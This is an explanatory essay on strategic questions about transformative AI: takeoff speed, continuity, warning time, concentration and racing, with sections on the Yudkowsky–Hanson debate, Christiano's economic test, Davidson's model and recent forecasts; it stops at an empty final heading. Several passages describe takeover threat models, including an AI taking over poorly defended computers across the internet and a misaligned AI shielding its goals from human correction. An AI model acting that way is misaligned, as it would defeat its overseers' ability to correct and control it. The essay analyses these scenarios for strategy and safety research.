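# Key strategic uncertainties about transformative AI: takeoff, warning time, concentration, racing and first-mover advantage

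## What the questions are and why the answers matter

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever form it takes. Many people who expect it also think it is dangerous, but they recommend very different responses: more research on how to control AI systems, international treaties, stronger regulators, agreed limits on development, or a faster national programme to build it before a rival does. Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about how the technology will arrive. For example, a regulator that learns from accidents may be most of what a country needs if AI spreads unevenly over thirty years, but it is of little help if one laboratory gets far ahead of everyone else within weeks.

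### The basic terms

The phrase "transformative AI" comes from the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a short definition and a long one. The short one is the comparison with the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under the long one, AI counts as transformative if it meets any of these conditions:

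- It can do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- It can do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the driver, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments could qualify as transformative AI even if it did not resemble a human mind and lacked many human abilities. Luke Muehlhauser later reported, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it, which is a reason to keep the long one in mind.

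Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower term for a single system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Researchers disagree on how to test for it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes testing for it with the cognitive batteries that psychologists use on people. François Chollet, an AI researcher, focuses instead on how efficiently a system learns new skills. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definition to assess the claim that existing systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under the family that measures task performance, failed under three others, and could not be settled under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour.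 The paper's evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. But researchers still disagree about what to measure, so any statement that AI has "reached human level" depends on which measure the speaker uses.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it.

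### When takeoff starts, how long it lasts, and whether it jumps

People often confuse these three things. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew takeoff as a curve that starts when a machine matches a representative human adult, passes the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and ends at a level vastly above that. He warned readers not to confuse when takeoff starts with how steep it is. Someone may think human-level AI is a century away and still expect it to become superintelligent within a week of arriving.

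Writers define "fast" and "slow" takeoff inconsistently. For Bostrom, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In a 2014 note for the Global Priorities Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord counted months as fast and years as slow, so a two-year takeoff is moderate in Bostrom's terms and slow in theirs. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later defined slow takeoff by the path of world economic growth instead. Two people can therefore agree on a forecast but disagree about whether to call it fast or slow, so it is nearly always clearer to give a number of years.

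The length of a takeoff matters because it limits how people can respond. Bostrom reasoned that if it took decades, governments could train new experts, try one approach after another, and negotiate treaties and ways to enforce them. If it took months or years, they could use existing institutions but would not have time to build new ones. If it took days, the outcome would depend on preparations already made. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the point to questions beyond controlling AI, such as the rights of digital beings, because rapid change would rule out the slow trial and error that usually settles such questions.

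The continuity of a takeoff is separate from its duration. Progress is continuous if each advance stays near the earlier trend, and discontinuous if an advance leaps years ahead of it. If capability, measured on an agreed scale, doubled every month, progress would be continuous even though capability grew a thousandfold in ten months. If one discovery put a laboratory five years ahead of the trend and progress then returned to its old pace, that would be a discontinuity, but the takeoff around it might still last decades. Continuity affects whether today's systems are a reliable guide to the next ones, but people also need time to use that guide, which depends on the takeoff's duration.

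### Where the list of questions comes from

Most of the questions are in Bostrom's book: how fast takeoff goes, whether the front-runner gains an overwhelming lead, whether states will see it coming, how openness affects who can make the last breakthrough, and how a race affects safety. He thought that analysing them was one of the best uses of money, since for many key parameters nobody knew whether more or less would be better. The aim was to find crucial considerations. His lecture slides, *Crucial Considerations*, define these as considerations that radically change the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal, and give the example of a voter. She should vote, to help the better candidate win. But one vote almost never decides an election, so she should spend the time elsewhere. Then again, the stakes are enormous, so perhaps she should vote after all. Each step reverses the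 previous conclusion, so someone who stops early may work hard in the wrong direction.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord applied this kind of reasoning to takeoff speed and gave two pieces of advice that seem to conflict. They judged slow takeoffs safer because researchers would know what sort of AI they faced, which could make their work several times more valuable, and because public concern might lead to hundreds of times as much research. They therefore advised people with any influence over takeoff speed to push for a slow takeoff. But they advised technical researchers to plan mostly for a fast one, because so little other work would be done in that case that each extra contribution would be more valuable.

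Advice on preparing for a fast takeoff can conflict with advice on making one less likely. AI modelled closely on the brain would probably be hard to understand and control, which would be dangerous in a fast takeoff. But the same opacity might stop it from rapidly redesigning itself, making a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively leaned towards brain-like AI.

In 2020 Michael Aird compiled questions scattered through the literature into a list, *Crucial questions for longtermists*, for the research group Convergence Analysis. (Longtermists give great weight to how present choices affect the far future.) He looked for questions on which people's differing beliefs shaped their strategies, questions whose answers would change somebody's plans, and questions that some people had overlooked. He left out anything on which all longtermists agree. Under AI he asked what form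 transformative AI would take, how discontinuous progress would be both before and after AI reached human level, and how far in advance, and how confidently, anyone would know that transformative AI was close.

Governments now plan around a similar list. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard for promising AI projects. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) works from six critical uncertainties, including how quickly capability grows, how concentrated frontier development will be and how far nations will cooperate. One of its five scenarios is called "Take-Off". The report gives no probabilities for the scenarios, so a department can use them to test a policy against several futures but not to decide which future to spend the most money preparing for.

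### What each answer favours

In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described how the first question changes a safety researcher's job. If takeoff is fast, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it already is, and the few people who worry about it must do most of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their designers intend. If powerful AI already matters a great deal before AGI, companies will meet many alignment problems in ordinary products and put large teams on them. The people who were already worried would then do better to predict what those teams will neglect. The other questions shift priorities in a similar way.

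| Question | Work that gains under one answer | Work that gains under the other |
|---|---|---|
| Does progress jump or climb? | Jump: alignment research done early by a few people; safeguards ready in advance | Climb: institutions that learn from experience; research on what industry will neglect |
| Does automated AI research speed itself up? | Yes: oversight inside the laboratories; agreed points at which to slow down | No: ordinary regulation, revised as evidence comes in |
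| How much warning will there be? | Little: action on forecasts alone | Much: incident reporting; laws and agreements drafted for the moment when support appears |
| Do general agents or narrower services come first? | Agents: research on the goals and containment of single systems | Services: product rules, liability, study of how many systems interact |
| How concentrated are the leading developers? | Few: audits of, and direct talks with, a handful of firms | Many: industry-wide standards; controls on computing hardware |
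| How open is AI research? | Open: defences against misuse by anyone | Closed: protection against theft; access for outside inspectors |
| Is there an arms race? | Yes: treaties and ways to verify them | No: national standards; restraint by single firms |
| What does the first to arrive gain? | Power over all rivals: promises to share the benefits, made early | A modest lead: competition policy; help for followers in adopting safety methods |
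| Will one project or many control the result? | One: checks on the people who run it | Many: bargaining and conflict prevention among them |

Some of this work is useful only for a limited time, such as getting firms to promise to share the benefits of AI. Bostrom suggested that firms commit to distributing to all of humanity any profits above a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year. This promise costs almost nothing while no firm seriously expects to reach the ceiling, but a firm that is visibly about to win has a strong reason to refuse.

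An illustration with invented numbers shows how much can hang on a single estimate. A funder can pay for one of two projects. Project A, early alignment research, cuts the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if takeoff is sudden and by 0.5 if it is gradual. Project B, a better regulator, cuts it by 0.2 points if takeoff is sudden and by 1.5 if it is gradual. Write *p* for the chance of a sudden takeoff. The expected benefits are:

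- Project A: 2*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 1.5*p*
- Project B: 0.2*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) = 1.5 − 1.3*p*

The two expected values are equal when 2.8*p* = 1, that is, when *p* is about 36%. A funder who puts *p* at 20% expects 0.8 points from A, the research, and 1.24 from B, the regulator, and should fund the regulator. A funder who puts it at 50% expects 1.25 from A and 0.85 from B, and should fund the research. Two funders with the same values and the same opinions of both projects would therefore choose differently if their estimates of *p* fell on either side of 36%.

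The same numbers can be used to estimate the value of knowing the answer. At the break-even point, either project has an expected value of about 1.04 points. A funder who knew in advance which takeoff was coming could choose the better project and expect about 1.68, a gain of 0.64 points. No study will provide that certainty, but this is the sort of gain Bostrom had in mind when he put strategic analysis near the top of his list.

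The calculation is also sensitive to guesses other than *p*, the chance of a sudden takeoff. Halving A's benefit in a sudden takeoff moves the break-even point from 36% to about 56%. The calculation also treats *p* as fixed, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord considered a mistake when choosing a strategic direction, because the choice may change the chance of a fast takeoff. If total risk is 30% after a sudden takeoff and 10% after a gradual one, a policy that makes a sudden takeoff five percentage points less likely cuts risk by one percentage point, about as much as either project does at break-even.

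There is also a case for leaving some of these questions for later. *Which questions can't we punt?* recommends concentrating on the early, mostly human part of the transition and postponing whatever can wait, because AI systems will later supply more and better thinking. One reader replied that nobody knows which topics will get that later attention. If there is only a 50% chance that others will do a hundred times as much work on a topic in time, early work on it keeps about half its expected value. In any case, the choice between projects A and B can't wait until a takeoff settles it, because A is useful only if the research is done before the takeoff.

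### How the answers depend on each other

A forecaster cannot fill in each row of the table separately, because the answers affect one another. A jump in capability shortens the warning because the systems just before it do not yet show what the next one can do. It also tends to widen the lead, because whoever makes the jump is the only one with the new capability until someone copies it. A wide enough lead concentrates control, since the leader may be able to disable its rivals.

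The chance of several outcomes occurring together depends on how closely they are linked. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance each to a sudden jump, very little warning and control by a single project. The chance of all three is 2.7% if they are independent, but close to 30% if a jump nearly always brings the other two. The Government Office for Science also had to consider how uncertainties combine when it built its first set of scenarios in 2023. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations, and 13 remained after the team removed the implausible and incoherent ones.

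These links are tendencies, and each can fail to hold. If the discovery behind a jump is already public, many developers may make the jump together, and nobody gains a lead. A large lead can also open up without a jump. Bostrom imagined a year-long takeoff, with nine months of slower progress until the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, then three months of explosive growth. A project that starts six months ahead finishes three months before its rival reaches the explosive phase. Bostrom also expected governments that saw a takeoff coming to nationalise the projects on their territory, so warning could put control in fewer hands.

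Most of the debate concerns three combinations of answers. The first view is that a single project will cross some threshold and pull far ahead of every rival before anyone can respond, so the outcome will depend on work finished beforehand. The second is that progress will be fast but continuous, AI will reshape the world before it surpasses people, and several developers will go through the change together. The third is that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity and computers did, at a pace that firms and institutions largely set.

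## The case for a sudden jump by one project

The argument that machines could improve themselves far beyond human intelligence is nearly as old as the field of AI. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He also thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who has done most to develop the argument since, now expects that building one with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

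### Effort and recalcitrance

Good's argument leaves open how fast this would happen. If each redesign brought half the gain of the one before, the gains would never add up to more than twice the first. Bostrom made the question more precise with a simple relation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the next improvement is to make. If optimisation power triples while recalcitrance halves, the system improves six times as fast. Bostrom thought optimisation power would probably rise, and recalcitrance might well fall, around the time a machine reached human level.

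Bostrom expected the effort spent on improving an AI system to rise in two stages. First, people would put in more money and talent once the system showed promise. Later, the system would do most of the work of improving itself, and from this point, which he called the crossover, every gain in ability would also add to the effort. In one of his illustrations, capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover, then doubles in seven and a half months, and has grown a thousandfold within 18 months of the crossover. These figures assume that improvements keep getting easier as the system gets better, and he offered them as only one possible path.

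Recalcitrance might fall because someone finds a single missing idea that had been holding everything else back. It might also only seem to fall. Suppose an AI has a set of specialised methods and a weak general reasoner, and uses whichever gives the better answer. Improving the general reasoner has no visible effect until it overtakes the specialised methods, after which the whole system improves at the reasoner's pace. Yudkowsky suggested that progress could also seem sudden because people exaggerate the differences in human intelligence. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, a dull person and Einstein are almost at the same point, so an AI climbing that scale at a steady pace could look stupid for years and then cross the human range in a month.

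*Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, breaks the argument into ten steps and finds that the weakest is the step from human level to the crossover, where a project supplies most of its own inputs. More effort does not by itself bring a project close to that point. For example, if staff spend 0.5% of their working time on Google searches, making search 10% faster saves 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. Bostrom called his relation only qualitative and did not rule out a slow takeoff. The case therefore needs an independent reason to think the feedback would be strong.

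### Chimpanzees and people

Human evolution is one such reason. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the subject with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts, reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. His argument from evolution runs roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. Humans do not have a hundred times a chimpanzee's computing power.
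2. Humans have nevertheless built science and industry, and chimpanzees have built nothing comparable.
3. A modest change in the brain can therefore bring an enormous change in what its owner achieves.
4. Evolution made this change by blind trial and error, without slowing down. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. So better minds did not become steadily harder to find, at least up to the human level.
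5. Engineers search more cleverly than evolution does, and an AI that redesigned itself could use each gain to make the next. It should therefore improve much faster.

Yudkowsky said that the gap between chimpanzees and humans only "lightly" suggests a threshold. Millions of years of evolution left time for many separate adaptations, so the gap may come from their combined effect rather than from one final change.

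Paul Christiano replies, as summarised in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, that chimpanzees are poor at accumulating culture because evolution was not selecting for that ability. If it had been selecting for it all along, human progress would have been much less abrupt. AI developers, by contrast, constantly select for usefulness, so usefulness should grow gradually. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* also attributes humanity's sudden rise to causes specific to evolution.

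A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* thought that simple changes with large effects probably did exist for chimpanzees, and that a sudden jump in AI depends on whether developers would miss such changes. If they overlooked one for years, its whole effect would arrive at once when somebody found it. Such an oversight is possible but becomes less likely as more people search.

Christiano's reply greatly weakens step 3 as a guide to AI. The problem with step 4 is that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger during human evolution, as Yudkowsky (2013) acknowledged in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Stronger selection could have kept the pace up even while each improvement became harder to find.

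### Chain reactions

Some processes behave differently once a quantity passes a threshold. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Yudkowsky used this pile to explain *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. While *k* was below 1, pulling a control rod out a little made the neutron level rise and then settle, but once *k* passed 1, the level kept rising.

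For AI, *k* would be the number of further improvements, each of the same size, that one improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.5, one improvement leads to a total of two, counting itself. If *k* is 0.9, the total is ten, and if it is 0.99, the total is a hundred. At 1 the total has no limit, which someone who had watched only the earlier totals would have little reason to expect.

The speed of growth also depends on the delay between one step and the next. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because it depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The delay is short for an AI that improves by rewriting its own code or renting more servers, and long for one that has to wait for new chip factories.

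Yudkowsky claimed that self-improvement should either run out quickly or explode. For steady growth at a pace people could follow, each improvement would have to become harder at exactly the right rate, and he saw no reason to expect that. He said he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent.

Hanson argued that in a real economy, dozens of factors speed each other up while others slow things down, and the usual result is exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model with one feedback loop and no friction will naturally produce explosive growth. He also pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and never pulled ahead of anyone else. Hanson thought this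 was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which come from a large community of builders and users.

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, examines the chimpanzee argument and others for expecting a jump. Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, and AI Impacts found no convincing argument that AI is more likely to produce one than any other technology. A low base rate does not refute a specific mechanism, but it means the mechanism needs direct evidence. In 2013 Yudkowsky had no such evidence from AI itself. Every AI system that tried to improve itself had soon stalled, which was consistent with both his theory and Hanson's.

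### Hardware waiting for software

The third argument is that there may already be what Bostrom called a hardware overhang, meaning that computers are powerful enough to run far better minds than anyone knows how to write. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a 2008 processor ran at two billion cycles a second. Yudkowsky suspected that a well-designed mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer. If so, whoever works out how to design one could run many fast copies at once on existing machines.

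More hardware would also be easy for an AI to get, whereas the human line took about five million years to grow its brain fivefold. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose next planned improvements would take fifty years. It then rents computers or takes over poorly defended ones across the internet. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it improve only ten times as fast, those improvements would take five years, and each later improvement to its code would apply to all the new machines.

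Bostrom also described a "content overhang", the store of existing writing that a machine could learn from once it could read well enough. A machine that read as well as a ten-year-old, but far faster, might absorb the Library of Congress in a few weeks.

One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why a human-level AI that could read so fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Similarly, a project that could buy more computers cheaply would have done so earlier. This happened with language models, which developers trained on much of the internet, using very large clusters of chips, while the models were still well below human level. The remaining argument for a sudden jump is that a project might find a much better algorithm, which would immediately run on all the chips that developers had bought for earlier ones.

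### One winner and one attempt

If these arguments hold, there will be little warning, because progress looks slow below the threshold and above it computers work far faster than people can respond. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI could go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that his core argument would still hold if the rise took two years. Hanson answered that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

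He expected a single winner because improvements would stay within the project that made them. AI programs in 2008 had such different designs that knowledge or code from one was of little use to another. One project's gains would therefore build on each other until that project had a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all its rivals together. This part of the case is much weaker now that most leading language models use versions of the same design, the transformer. Hanson had listed shared standards and leaked information among the things that keep competitors close together.

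The most serious consequence is that alignment has to work the first time, whereas engineers can normally test a machine, watch it fail and repair it. Yudkowsky expected a carelessly built AI to keep changing itself, with its goals drifting, until it was capable enough to protect those goals from any further change, including correction by people. This argument applies even without a jump if people lose the ability to correct an AI before they have learned how to align it, though a jump would give them less time to learn.

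### Why holders of this view want to stop

In 2008 Yudkowsky's answer was to build the first superintelligence with extreme care. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he was a research fellow, now wants governments to prevent anyone from building one until it is safe, perhaps for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted the terms for MIRI. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

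- Nobody may train an AI using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is less than some well-known 2025 models used. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many.
- Training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.
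- Members may use sanctions against violators and, if those fail, disrupt their projects by other means.

The plan depends on several assumptions, most of which Scher and colleagues defend openly. They think alignment is probably very hard, that developers are not on course to solve it in time, and that early AGI systems may be unable or unwilling to solve it for them. Nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, so the limit has to be low. They expect at least one AI-enabled technology to be too dangerous to defend against. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

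The possibility of a jump matters most for the ban on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. Steady progress would at least be visible in advance. But according to the same research, the transformer alone produced a 7.2-fold saving, equal to about two years' progress. Another invention like it could undermine the agreement with little warning.

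The rest of the case for stopping depends less on a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, and they expect automated AI research to produce superhuman systems in months or a few years, not days. Someone who expects continuous progress could accept all of this, unless they also think that people can learn alignment from one generation of AI to the next, because a long halt is justified only if that kind of learning fails. The drafters concede that the political will does not yet exist, that covert projects might escape detection, and that a country that kept its chips could break out of the agreement quickly.

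### How they read the progress of language models

Since 2020, language models have improved mostly through their developers' work rather than by redesigning themselves. In 2008, Yudkowsky considered a similar case, in which researchers with only partial understanding push an AI smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this was possible but unlikely, and rightly said that if it happened, it would count against him "to some degree".

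He also said that his theory rules out one outcome, in which developers push an AI past the level of a very smart human and it keeps improving smoothly without an explosion. This makes the theory testable, although whether AI has reached that level depends on how one measures it.

Proponents of a sudden jump put more weight on how far the models have come. Scher and colleagues note that in five years AI went from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions, and that a few more years at this pace could take it well past people in nearly every field. This is a reason to hurry, but it depends on the trend continuing, while the original case for a sudden jump was that trends would break.

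*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), concedes that language and science may not be thresholds for AI as they were for our ancestors, because language models had some of both from the start. But humans may have crossed their threshold only once many abilities were good enough at the same time. AI may still lack one or two, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and could jump when it gains the last one. This version of the argument is easier to check than the older ones because it names the missing abilities. If developers add them and capability keeps rising at its earlier rate, people who hold this view will have to find another threshold or give up the idea.

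## The case for fast but continuous progress

People who hold the second view mostly share the first group's alarm about superintelligence, but they expect the years before it to look very different. Paul Christiano, who has led alignment research at OpenAI, set out this view in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He thought that proponents of a jump were picturing a world much like that of 2018, except that one project was about to overpower everyone else. He expected weaker AI systems to transform the world before anyone built the most powerful ones. He called this "slow takeoff", which is confusing because it means that AI has large effects sooner.

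### A test based on economic growth

Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. The world economy grows at roughly 3% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff includes growth about six times as fast as today's. He expected AI to take years, rather than months or decades, to go from being able to bring 50% growth to being able to bring 100%. But he put the chance of a fast takeoff, by this test, at about 30%.

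An economy can pass the test and still change abruptly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* treats AI as a perfect substitute for people, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and supposes that AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the years run like this:

| Year | AI output | World output | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
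| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

World output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and with a little growth in human output it would fully double before the one-year doubling in year 5. So this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. Yet AI's share of world output rises from a tenth in year 2 to three quarters in year 5.

The test can also pick up events unrelated to technology. For AI Impacts, Kokotajlo searched estimates of past world output for cases that would fail a version of the test with longer periods. In one case that came close, output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, though it had not doubled in the previous 1,200 years. But output had shrunk between 1100 and 1300, so part of that doubling was recovery.

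### Why a worse version should come first

Christiano's main argument has two premises. A slightly worse version of any system is easier to build, so somebody will probably build it first. And a slightly worse version of a world-changing system would change the world almost as much. That version should have a slightly worse predecessor of its own, and so on back to systems with modest effects. Competition makes these intermediate systems more likely, because a firm that can already sell a weaker system has little reason to wait for a better one.

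For AI to jump in the way Yudkowsky expects, the system just below the threshold must be nearly useless, and the first one above it must already be overwhelmingly powerful. The second premise is the more doubtful one. A flying machine with 95% of the lift it needs is useless as transport because it stays on the ground, but the first machine to cross that threshold wasn't much more useful. The Wright brothers' first powered flight, in 1903, covered about 37 metres, and aircraft needed years of ordinary improvement before they mattered much in war or trade.

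Nuclear weapons came close to meeting both conditions, and Christiano named them as the biggest exception to his argument. A bomb with too little uranium for a chain reaction fails completely instead of being slightly weaker. But physicists had a specific reason to expect this before anyone built a bomb. Christiano said that an equally strong reason for AI would more or less persuade him, but that he had not found one.

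Christiano considered other arguments for a sudden jump besides the comparison with chimpanzees. He replied that if AGI will improve itself, a worse version will too, but more slowly. If enlarging a trained model brings a leap in ability, somebody will already have trained a smaller or cruder one. If AGI can spread through the economy much faster than earlier technology, a worse AGI will spread at an intermediate speed. This kind of reply works well against the self-improvement argument, because a system with half the ability would plausibly achieve a good part of the effect. It is weaker against the argument that AGI depends on a single missing idea, since part of the idea may give nothing. Christiano could only respond to that argument by asking why anyone should expect AGI to depend on one idea.

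Yudkowsky objected that this position is too easy to defend afterwards. In a comment that the blog Astral Codex Ten reprinted, he discussed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. He accepted that its playing strength might form a smooth curve if plotted only within DeepMind's London office from 2014 to 2018, but to everyone outside, the program arrived suddenly. With enough freedom to choose the measure, the group and the dates, anyone can draw a fairly straight line through almost any history. The complaint is fair, and it is the best reason to keep a test like Christiano's, which at least fixes the measure in advance.

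### Davidson's simulation

Christiano's argument gives no dates or durations beyond "years". Tom Davidson, working for Open Philanthropy, tried to supply them in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He assumed that AI becomes steadily more capable as developers use more computing power and better algorithms. Multiplying the two gives "effective compute": an algorithm that needs half as many operations for the same result counts as a doubling. His main inputs were:

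- the effective compute needed to train AI that could do all human cognitive work
- how much less would be enough for AI that could do 20% of it, weighted by economic value
- how fast spending on chips and research would grow
- how much further research would improve chips and algorithms

As effective compute grows in each simulated year, AI can do a larger share of tasks, including some of the research on chips and algorithms. That research then speeds up, so effective compute grows by more the following year. The length of the takeoff depends on the size of the gap between automating 20% of tasks and automating 100%, and on how quickly the industry crosses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. At tenfold growth a year, crossing the gap takes four years. If AI's own research raises growth to thirtyfold a year,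 it takes about two years and eight months.

Davidson's central result in 2023 was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, and would become significantly superhuman within a year after that. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compared this to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, from the research group Epoch AI, lets readers change the model's inputs. Epoch's staff had coded the model and run the simulations for Davidson.

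Davidson built continuity into the simulation, so it is no evidence against a jump. If effective compute is the wrong measure, or if AI suddenly gains some crucial ability at a certain level of effective compute, the three-year figure means little. But he did show that someone can reject every argument for a threshold and still expect only a few years between AI that is commercially important and AI that exceeds people at everything.

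### From years to months

Later scenarios are faster still. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes, month by month, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and the researchers can no longer follow what it is doing. The takeoff, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, happens within 2027. Each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, without any single invention that changes everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

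The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind that scenario, published a second one, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It mainly recommends an international slowdown, but it also describes what happens otherwise. In the launch post, the nonprofit put the arrival of superintelligence at 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did nothing decisive. It gave a wider range of one to ten years for the arrival of smarter-than-human AI in the real world.

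Kokotajlo's own forecast has changed a good deal since. In an interview recorded that same month and published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that by November all the forecasters on his team expected it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define the milestone as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

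The main reason for the change was an estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI was already speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. That put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%.

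A forecast that moves by about a year within a few months depends heavily on its latest evidence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures of progress had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Still, the new date doesn't require an intelligence explosion. One of the team's simplest methods extends the recent trend in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, and also gives 2027.

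Others looked at the same evidence and predicted later dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the chance of full automation of AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) rebuilt the team's model so that AI can improve at two kinds of judgement at different rates. The first is predicting whether a small experiment will work at full scale, which AI can practise because the answer comes back quickly. The second is judging whether a good score reflects anything useful outside the laboratory, which is harder to practise. If AI improves at the second only a sixth as fast as at the first, the model puts the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if the rates are equal. This difference of about 20 months depends on a ratio that nobody has measured well.

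In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Both agreed that a one-in-five chance is enough to require a serious plan.

Christiano himself now gives very short timelines. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if nobody slowed down, and he saw very little chance of a smooth transition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarked that apart from the timing, the world Christiano described was close to the one he might have outlined in 2016.

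The timing, though, fits badly with Christiano's economic test. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2027 and world output doubles during 2029. To pass the test, output would have to double over the four years from 2025 to 2028. After growing about 3% in each of the first two years, it would have to grow about 37% in each of the next two. The world could still pass if factories, robots and permits held the economy back for several years after the laboratories had succeeded, but it would pass because deployment was slow, even if the change in AI itself had taken only months. An economic test is therefore a poor guide to whether people will keep control, which they could lose before growth picks up.

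### What people could do with the time

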